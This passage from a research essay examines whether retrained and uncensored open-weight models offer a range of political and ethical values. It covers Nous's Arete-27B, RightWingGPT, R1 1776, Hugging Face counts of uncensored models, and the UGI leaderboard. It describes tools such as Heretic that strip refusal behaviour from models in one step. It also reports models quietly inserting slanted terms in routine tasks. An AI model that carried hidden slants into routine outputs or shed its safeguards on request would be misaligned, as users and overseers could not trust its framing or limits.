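Ozerov, whose study came out a few weeks before Arete, found that some retrained versions of Qwen had a weaker pro-China lean but that the original lean "can still creep out". The study's other results suggest that this might happen when a model is prompted in Chinese or given routine tasks. Most models were more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the gap was much larger for Chinese models. Telling a model that it was working inside a company in the United States generally reduced the lean. In routine, non-political tasks,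 some models inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, which a user who doesn't check the output could easily miss. Nous drew its prompts from English-language sources on openly political subjects, where a retrained Qwen probably shows the least of its original lean.

Western models can show such a slant too. Fortune (2026) describes a study that asked them the same political questions in two languages. Raters found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus. These are older models, and very probably neither OpenAI nor Anthropic intended the difference. If the slant comes from Chinese-language training text, an American teacher model may have some of it too.

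Other evidence suggests the slant is shallow. China Media Project (2026) asked a Qwen model about China's international reputation and forced its reasoning to begin with a line about remembering what its fine-tuning had taught it to say. The model then listed instructions. It may have made up the list to complete the forced opening, but if developers did teach it these instructions during fine-tuning, more fine-tuning could plausibly overwrite them.

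*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a test of whether a student model inherits censorship from its Chinese teacher. The American company CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. DeepSeek's model responded that there was no evidence that camps for Uyghurs existed, while the student responded that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one teacher and one student and didn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The date confusion that Engels and Nanda studied did transfer, so whether a student inherits a trait seems to vary from case to case.

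### From "neutrally aligned" to "Western values"

Arete is hard to reconcile with how Nous has described its other models. Nous announced Hermes 4 as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned". Hermes 4.3 is an especially close comparison because Nous also built it on a Chinese base model, ByteDance's Seed 36B. Nous described Hermes 4.3 as "aligned to you" with "broadly neutral alignment".

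On one reading, Nous has moved from neutrality to advocacy. It used to object to models that imposed an authority's morality on users, and now it has picked a morality and trained it into a model. Its wording has also shifted from "aligned to you", which referred to the user. In the Arete announcement, Nous says it is important for labs and researchers to make models that fit "their values and worldviews", meaning those of the labs and researchers.

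The other reading is that Nous has started to deliver what Hartford asked for, a model for every group. Nous stated the new values openly in the title and released them in a separately named model, Arete, instead of adding them to Hermes. It also published the parameters, the test and the training data. Because the dataset contains both models' answers to each prompt, someone who preferred Qwen's could use it to train a model in the opposite direction. Nous was never indifferent to values, either. It has described its mission as advancing "human rights and freedoms", which is hardly a neutral aim in a dispute with the Chinese Communist Party.

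The second reading is a more persuasive defence of releasing Arete, but it doesn't make the model an example of user alignment. Nous promised individuals a model that would take on their own values, and a model with Western values is aligned only with users who share them. Arete could still be steerable, but Nous's test doesn't measure this, because it includes no requests for Arete to argue Beijing's side. Dierking and colleagues found that long one-sided training can weaken that ability, so it would be worth testing.

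### Other models with new values

The AI search company Perplexity did something similar in February 2025 with DeepSeek's R1. It retrained the model to remove Communist Party censorship, according to its model card, *R1 1776*. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected about 40,000 user prompts in several languages, according to the *R1 1776* entry in the software directory There's AI For That. The American Declaration of Independence dates from 1776, and eWeek reported that the model's name stood for freedom of information.

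Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely it was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer, and separate tests showed no harm to its mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity concluded that the model gives "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". The evasion test supports only part of this claim, because it checks for censorship and not for bias. Perplexity's users learned what the company had removed but couldn't tell from the word "unbiased" what outlook had replaced it, whereas Nous's label is blunter and more informative.

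David Rozado had already shown in 2023 that the same could be done within American politics. He wanted a counterpart to ChatGPT, which tests rated as left of centre, so he trained an OpenAI model on right-leaning answers. According to a post on the Fourmilab forum, the training set had 5,282 pairs of prompts and answers, including some that another OpenAI model had rephrased to enlarge the set. The result, openly named RightWingGPT, landed roughly opposite ChatGPT on a political compass. Such tests have the weaknesses that Röttger and colleagues identified, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a shift this large.

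Rozado didn't think people should use RightWingGPT alone. A later project with the writer Steve McIntosh combined it with LeftWingGPT and a third model, DepolarizingGPT, which tries to integrate the two positions. Users would see all three answers to a question, and Fox News quoted Rozado's hope that people could "expand beyond their own views". The Fulcrum published the argument that declaring a bias is better than denying it. Combining partisan models this way produces something close to Overton pluralism, but only within the range of American politics, and a user in Jakarta or Warsaw might find none of the three very familiar.

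New values needn't be political. *Qwen3.5 9B Base Humane Interiority* is a small Qwen model retrained towards benevolence and universalism and away from achievement and power, four of the basic human values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. According to its model card, the developer pushed the model's own activations in the desired direction instead of using a teacher model, recorded how it then answered scenarios that set the values against each other, and trained it on 100 preference pairs based on those answers. The card gives no evidence that this changed the model's values.

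### The price of a new stance

RightWingGPT cost less than $300 to train, trial and test. Nous hasn't put a price on Arete, but a rough estimate is possible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, and Razzaq reports 52.8 million tokens:

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (52.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

A data-centre chip that managed 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 12 hours, or 24 if that token count covers only one of the two passes through the data. At a few dollars an hour, renting the chips for the final run would probably have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Collecting the prompts, generating and checking the answers, and building the test must have taken much more money and time.

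Retraining can shift a model's stance even when nobody intends it to. Willison (2024) describes Leonard Lin's tests of Qwen 2, in which the model produced the claim that Taiwan had never been a country. Hartford's retrained versions, called Dolphin, seemed to have little or none of this slant. Refusal ablation doesn't reliably shift stances, probably because it gives the model no new answers to learn from.

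This low cost supports Hartford's hope. A church or a political party that can write several thousand good answers could afford its own model, and as the Manhattan Institute notes, cheap fine-tuning has moved models left, right and to the centre. But anyone who wants a slanted model can also have one, and some won't disclose the slant in the model's name. Political campaigns are obvious customers, and *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models* (Korver, Mostagir and Reda, 2026) lists them among the uses for which an ideologically aligned model can be an advantage.

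A system prompt takes even less work, as Ko's four sentences about Taiwan showed. But retraining changes the default, which is an advantage for people who want Arete's new framing because they get it without writing an instruction.

A partisan model can add to pluralism across models only if it offers an outlook that was missing and people can run it. Arete is easy to run, because a compressed copy takes up 17.2 gigabytes and fits on a good home graphics card. Its combination of Qwen's skills with a Western framing of China is new, but the framing was already available in Google's Gemma and Meta's Muse Glimmer, which are also open, are about the same size, and already scored as Western on Nous's test. Nous was worried that the leading labs' models have similar outlooks, but it took a model that differed from them and made it more similar. The original Qwen is still available, so no outlook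 has disappeared.

RightWingGPT would have added more variety, because most chat models at the time leaned left. But the public never got to use it, because Rozado could afford to train it but not to host it.

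## Does the supply of uncensored models offer a range of values?

Arete-27B and RightWingGPT are unusual because their makers set out to give them particular views. The makers of most uncensored models only want the models to stop refusing requests. They have published thousands of these models, which could easily share a few outlooks rather than offer the variety Hartford had in mind. How much choice people have depends on which models the makers start from, what they change, and which of the resulting models people use.

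### Counting uncensored models

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything published there by 15 prolific makers. GPT-5 sorted the resulting 17,727 repositories and discarded about 30% as irrelevant. The rest dated from January 2024 to early March 2026 and included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies (which run more easily on ordinary computers), 547 blends of several models, and 178 datasets that GPT-5 labelled malicious. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, so the counts are approximate.

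At least 1,055 accounts made the original uncensored models, and 61% of those accounts made only one. But just three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies. The largest, mradermacher, which takes requests from the public, published 36%.

Copying makes models hard to withdraw. One of the three accounts, Triangle104, has disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models survive elsewhere. Copying would protect a model with an unusual outlook if somebody published one, but it doesn't add any outlooks, because a compressed copy is the same model with its parameters rounded.

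Making an original has also become very easy. Until late 2025, removing a model's refusal direction required a fair amount of knowledge about how language models work inside. A free tool called Heretic reduced the job to one command. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025, but it accounted for 55.5% of new originals in November and 54% in the first months of 2026. Makers published about 89 originals a month before Heretic and about 338 a month afterwards. One of them, MuXodious, used it on models from 72 families in 79 days.

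Someone working at that speed probably isn't thinking about what each model should believe. Refusal ablation doesn't reliably shift a model's stance either, so much of the recent growth is probably in models that roughly keep their original outlook.

10a Labs recorded where the models came from, how they spread and what people built with them, but it didn't ask the models questions about politics or ethics. We can only infer their values from their ancestry and from studies of a few individual models.

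### Thousands of descendants, a few ancestors

Training a capable base model from scratch takes trillions of words and a great deal of computing power, so few organisations do it. Most people start from somebody else's model instead, because altering one is cheap. Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

The default model on Venice, for example, began as Mistral Small, which the French company Mistral AI trained. Venice commissioned Hartford to uncensor it, and other people then published 73 repackaged versions of the result. A search of Hugging Face would find 74 uncensored models that all come from the same original model and the same set of alterations.

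10a Labs traced 57% of the models to Western developers and 38% to Chinese ones. Among the Western models whose base it could identify, Llama accounted for 52%, Gemma for 17% and Mistral for 15%. Qwen accounted for 80% of the Chinese ones. Multiplying these figures gives a rough share for each family (slightly too high, because some models have an unknown base):

| Family | Original developer | Rough share of uncensored models |
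|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 30% |
| Llama | Meta | 30% |
| Gemma | Google | 10% |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | 9% |
| Everything else | various or unknown | 21% |

One way to summarise this is to ask how often two models picked at random would belong to the same family. If *pᵢ* is the share of family *i*, the chance is

Σ pᵢ² ≈ 0.30² + 0.30² + 0.10² + 0.09² ≈ 0.20

The smaller families add very little to the sum. Dividing 1 by 0.20 gives 5, which economists and ecologists would call the effective number of families. These thousands of models are about as varied in ancestry as a collection of five equally common families.

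There could be more than five outlooks. Different generations of Llama may differ in outlook, and retraining can change a model's stance a lot, as when Hartford's version of Qwen 2 lost most or all of its slant on Taiwan. A blend of two models might also fall somewhere between them.

It could also be lower, because models from different developers sometimes lean the same way. When Ceron and colleagues tested OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia on European policy questions, all three leaned in very similar directions, for instance towards welfare spending and environmental protection. The main exception was that Pythia slightly favoured restricting migration. A user who rejected one of these models for its politics would have gained little by switching to another.

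Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Since then the share has stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs thinks the share rose because Qwen was widely available, not because makers preferred Chinese models. Some of the most productive makers still use mostly Western models.

The growth in uncensored models of Chinese origin may be the biggest gain in variety of stance in the dataset, though the gain seems to have been accidental. Ko found that the uncensored versions of Qwen and of NVIDIA's Bolt gave very different answers about Taiwan. Two years earlier, users had few uncensored models of Chinese origin to choose from. But the gain is clearest on subjects where Chinese and American developers differ, and it doesn't mean that the two families also disagree about abortion or taxation.

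A model's ancestry may affect both its stances and how easily users can change them. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to direct political questions with their answers under four other prompting methods. DeepSeek kept its pro-Chinese-government positions every time, while Mistral changed its positions the most. The experiment tested the developers' own models, but if uncensored versions inherit these tendencies, someone who wants a model to adopt their politics might do better with a descendant of Mistral than with one of DeepSeek, even if both answer every question.

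### Do ordinary open models add more variety?

Makers of uncensored models rely on much the same developers as others who adapt open models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counted over 113,000 models built on Qwen by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 on Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) that the Qwen figure had passed 170,000 by late 2026. Alibaba counts over 300,000, according to a company statement reported by Fortune (2026).

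Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that many more organisations released open models in 2025, yet a growing share of adapted models were based on models from five of them: Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek. The financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) that most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some of these were only compressed or converted for different hardware.

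*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face as family trees and measured how traits pass from a model to its descendants. It took the traits from metadata and model cards, but model cards seldom state a model's position on issues such as assisted dying. Nobody seems to have done the same for stances, which would mean asking a few hundred parent models and their descendants the same questions.

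Use is more concentrated than supply. In Sokhansanj's data, the top 5% of providers received over 60% of downloads of uncensored models, and the top 20 providers received nearly 86%. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since one person may download the same model several times, and someone who uses a model through a hosted service may not be counted. Still, an unusual model that nobody downloads adds very little to the range of opinions people encounter. 华尔街见闻 notes that 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime.

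### What people build with uncensored models

10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General-purpose chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. Most of the other named categories were for coding, erotic role-play or erotic stories. No named category was for members of a religion, political party or culture, although the "other specialized use cases" could include a few such projects.

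10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless applications, so a tool that summarises documents counts as ambiguous if it runs on an uncensored model. The 25% figure is therefore more informative than the 75%, but both depend on an automatic classification that nobody checked.

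Hartford's Dolphin models are used in 30% of the applications. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, a program for running models at home. Ollama's library includes Dolphin, so a programmer can add it with one command. Instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. Many programmers seem to take the uncensored model that is easiest to install.

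For most of these purposes, how the model answers contested questions doesn't matter much. Someone testing a company's network for weaknesses needs a model that will write attack code, regardless of how it answers questions about the welfare state. These uses fit the usefulness argument for uncensored models much better than the pluralism argument. The chatbots are harder to judge, because their developers could have put any values in the system prompts, and 10a Labs doesn't report what the prompts contain.

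Venice offers more choice than most of these applications. 10a Labs reports that it lists 144 models for text, images and video, and that it sells uncensored models, including one made with Heretic, alongside GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini. If its users find a range of values there, some of that range comes from the big companies' models.

### What the UGI Leaderboard rewards

Makers of uncensored models can compare their work on the UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) Leaderboard, which the Hugging Face user DontPlanToEnd runs. It tests whether a model knows about sensitive subjects and whether it is willing to discuss them. By mid-2026 the leaderboard had about 1,800 likes on Hugging Face, and people were still asking for tests of new models, including a version of Gemma 4 labelled "OBLITERATED".

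Another user has turned its scores into a formula for choosing a model, the *UGI Index*:

UGI Index = (3 × UGI + 2 × NatInt + Writing) × W/10

NatInt is a score for general intelligence, and W/10 is a rating of willingness out of ten. Suppose a model scores 40 on each of the first three measures, so the bracket comes to 240. Its index is 2,400 if its willingness is 10 but 960 if its willingness is 4, even though its knowledge and writing ability are the same in both cases.

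The formula doesn't measure values, so two models with the same scores would tie even if one always defended abortion rights and the other always opposed them. A model for a strict religious school would do badly because it is supposed to decline some subjects. The formula is only one person's rule of thumb, but a maker who wanted to climb this ranking would have a strong reason to remove every refusal and none to offer a new outlook.

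In the discussion *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, DontPlanToEnd planned to give every model the Political Compass Test and report the result separately from the UGI score, so that people could sort models from left to right. Other users objected that two axes were too few, and DontPlanToEnd came to like the idea of a test with twelve. The discussion contains no results.

One user suggested having models take the test in the role of someone else, such as Hitler, to see whether they would leave their usual outlook. This is close to a test of steerable pluralism, and it would have better shown whether a model could take on users' values. DontPlanToEnd instead wanted to measure the model's default stance, or what "the model itself generally thinks".

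DontPlanToEnd was also inclined to remove the "neutral" option, in case models used it to refuse. This is understandable on a leaderboard about refusals, but forcing a choice would also hide two-sided answers. When models didn't pick an option, Röttger and colleagues found two-sided answers far more often than refusals.

### Does decentralised training change who decides?

If a few companies decide what goes into the ancestor models, one remedy would be to let more people take part in training them. Nous Research built a network called Psyche for this purpose. Its *Democratizing AI* lists "models that aren't controlled by any single entity" among the promised benefits.

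Psyche lets computers in different places train one model together. Each computer holds a copy of the model. A program on the Solana blockchain, which Nous calls the coordinator, supplies the random numbers that determine which part of the training data each computer gets. The computer works out how the parameters should change to fit its part better, then compresses the result and shares it with the others. They all apply the same update:

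wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Qₜ

Here *wₜ* stands for the parameters at step *t*, *Qₜ* for the compressed update, and η for the step size. The update depends on the data and the training objective, and who owns the computers shouldn't affect it. People with different religious or political views who lend their machines to the same run should therefore all help produce the same model.

Nous treats any departure from this as an attack. Some computers repeat others' work to catch false results, and Nous worries that lax checks would open the training to "subtle and consistent influence by attackers". This is a sensible precaution for a shared project, but it means that people can't influence the model's values just by contributing computing power. They would need a say in the base model, the data or the objective.

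Nous trained Hermes 4.3 on Psyche. The table compares the arrangements with those for INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect released in November 2025 and described in Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3*:

| | Hermes 4.3 | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 24 Psyche nodes in data centres, with no owners named | One cluster of 512 chips, which Prime Intellect managed |
| Base model | Nous chose ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B | Prime Intellect chose Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air |
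| Training material | Nous used its own Hermes 4 recipe with a larger dataset | Prime Intellect chose example answers and tasks |
| What the training rewards | Matching the example answers | Matching example answers, then succeeding at tasks in maths, code, science, logic and research |

In both cases an American company chose a Chinese base model and decided what to teach it. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* cites size, reasoning and the ability to use tools as reasons for choosing ByteDance's model, but doesn't mention the model's values. Psyche also wasn't open to everyone at the start. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* describes a plan to screen the providers of computing power centrally during the test phase and drop the screening over time.

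Hermes 4.3 comes close to a controlled experiment, because Nous Research trained it twice, once on Psyche and once in the conventional way. The Psyche version did somewhat better on most benchmarks. For example, it scored 77.9 on the instruction-following test IFEval, compared with 73.9 for the other version, according to a copy of the model card on Hugging Face. Nous published both versions, so researchers could ask them the same political questions. There is little reason to expect their answers to differ systematically, since the base model and the training recipe were the same.

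Nous had more freedom with Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that it began training from scratch on the Psyche network. It wanted a base model "representative of the entirety of the creative output of humanity", and it avoided specialised datasets that mainly raise benchmark scores. But Nous chose the datasets, and it removed some of the less common languages from one of them. Although there may have been good technical reasons for this, it reduced the representation of those languages' speakers in a model that was supposed to represent everybody, and they couldn't have reversed it by lending a computer to the network.

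Prime Intellect has moved away from distributed training, at least for its larger models. It presented INTELLECT-2 as the first model of its size to use globally distributed reinforcement learning, but it trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster. *INTELLECT-3.1* describes further training on maths, coding, software engineering and agent tasks.

Prime Intellect lets outsiders influence what a model learns, through a public collection of over 500 training tasks. In principle, a community could add tasks that reward its own values. But this kind of training needs a way to score each answer. A program can check a proof or run code, but it can't check whether mercy should outweigh justice in a given case, so somebody would have to write a rubric and defend it.

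### Models for particular communities

Some communities have chosen their training data themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the parameters, the data and the training code.

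These projects give communities much more control than Psyche gives its contributors, but neither is quite what Hartford asked for. Speech models help people use their language, which doesn't require a position on assisted dying. A national model has to serve citizens who disagree, so it can't simply reflect one group's outlook. The Swiss model might still answer differently from an American one, and because its data is public, researchers could investigate why.

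If communities did have models of their own, software could combine them. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues proposed this in *Modular Pluralism* (2024). Their system pairs a large general model with several smaller ones, each trained on text from a particular community. It handles the three kinds of pluralism differently:

- For Overton pluralism, every community model comments on the question, and the large model combines the comments into one answer.
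- For steerable pluralism, the large model picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and bases its answer on it.
- For distributional pluralism, the system averages the answer probabilities it gets with each community model, weighting each community by its share of the population.

The weighted average is easy to work through with the assisted dying example. Suppose a religious community makes up 20% of the public and splits 20/70/10 over the three answers ("only in terminal illness", "never" and "whenever a competent adult asks"). Everyone else splits 70/20/10. The combined shares are then

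0.2 × (20, 70, 10) + 0.8 × (70, 20, 10) = (60, 30, 10)

which are exactly the public's views in the earlier example. The system would also keep the community's own view available to anyone who asked for it, instead of losing it in the average. A group that the system had left out could train a small model and add it, without retraining the large one.

Someone would still have to decide which communities get a model and how much weight each receives. In the example, raising the religious community's weight from 20% to 40% would change the combined shares to 50/40/10. A community that disagrees internally also has to decide whose writing to train its model on. This is a more open way of making these choices than leaving them to a web archive.

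The uncensored models on Hugging Face wouldn't be much use as parts for such a system, which needs models that differ from one another in known ways. A Heretic edit of Llama comes with no description of whose views it represents. But the large model also has to report views its developer dislikes, and an uncensored model could help with that.

It isn't clear how many models exist of the kind Hartford called for. The clearest examples so far are Arete-27B and Rozado's three political models. The surveys can't establish the number because they searched for signs that somebody had removed a model's safeguards. Sokhansanj's search terms included "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "unfilter", but nothing like "Catholic", "socialist" or "Indonesian". A model that a church had trained to be stricter than ChatGPT would not have appeared in the results unless its description contained one of the search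 terms.

A church may not need to publish a model. It could write a system prompt for an ordinary assistant and give it religious texts to consult, and a count of repositories would not include that. Researchers would get a better count by asking each community what it uses, who made it, and whether its members recognise their own views in the answers.
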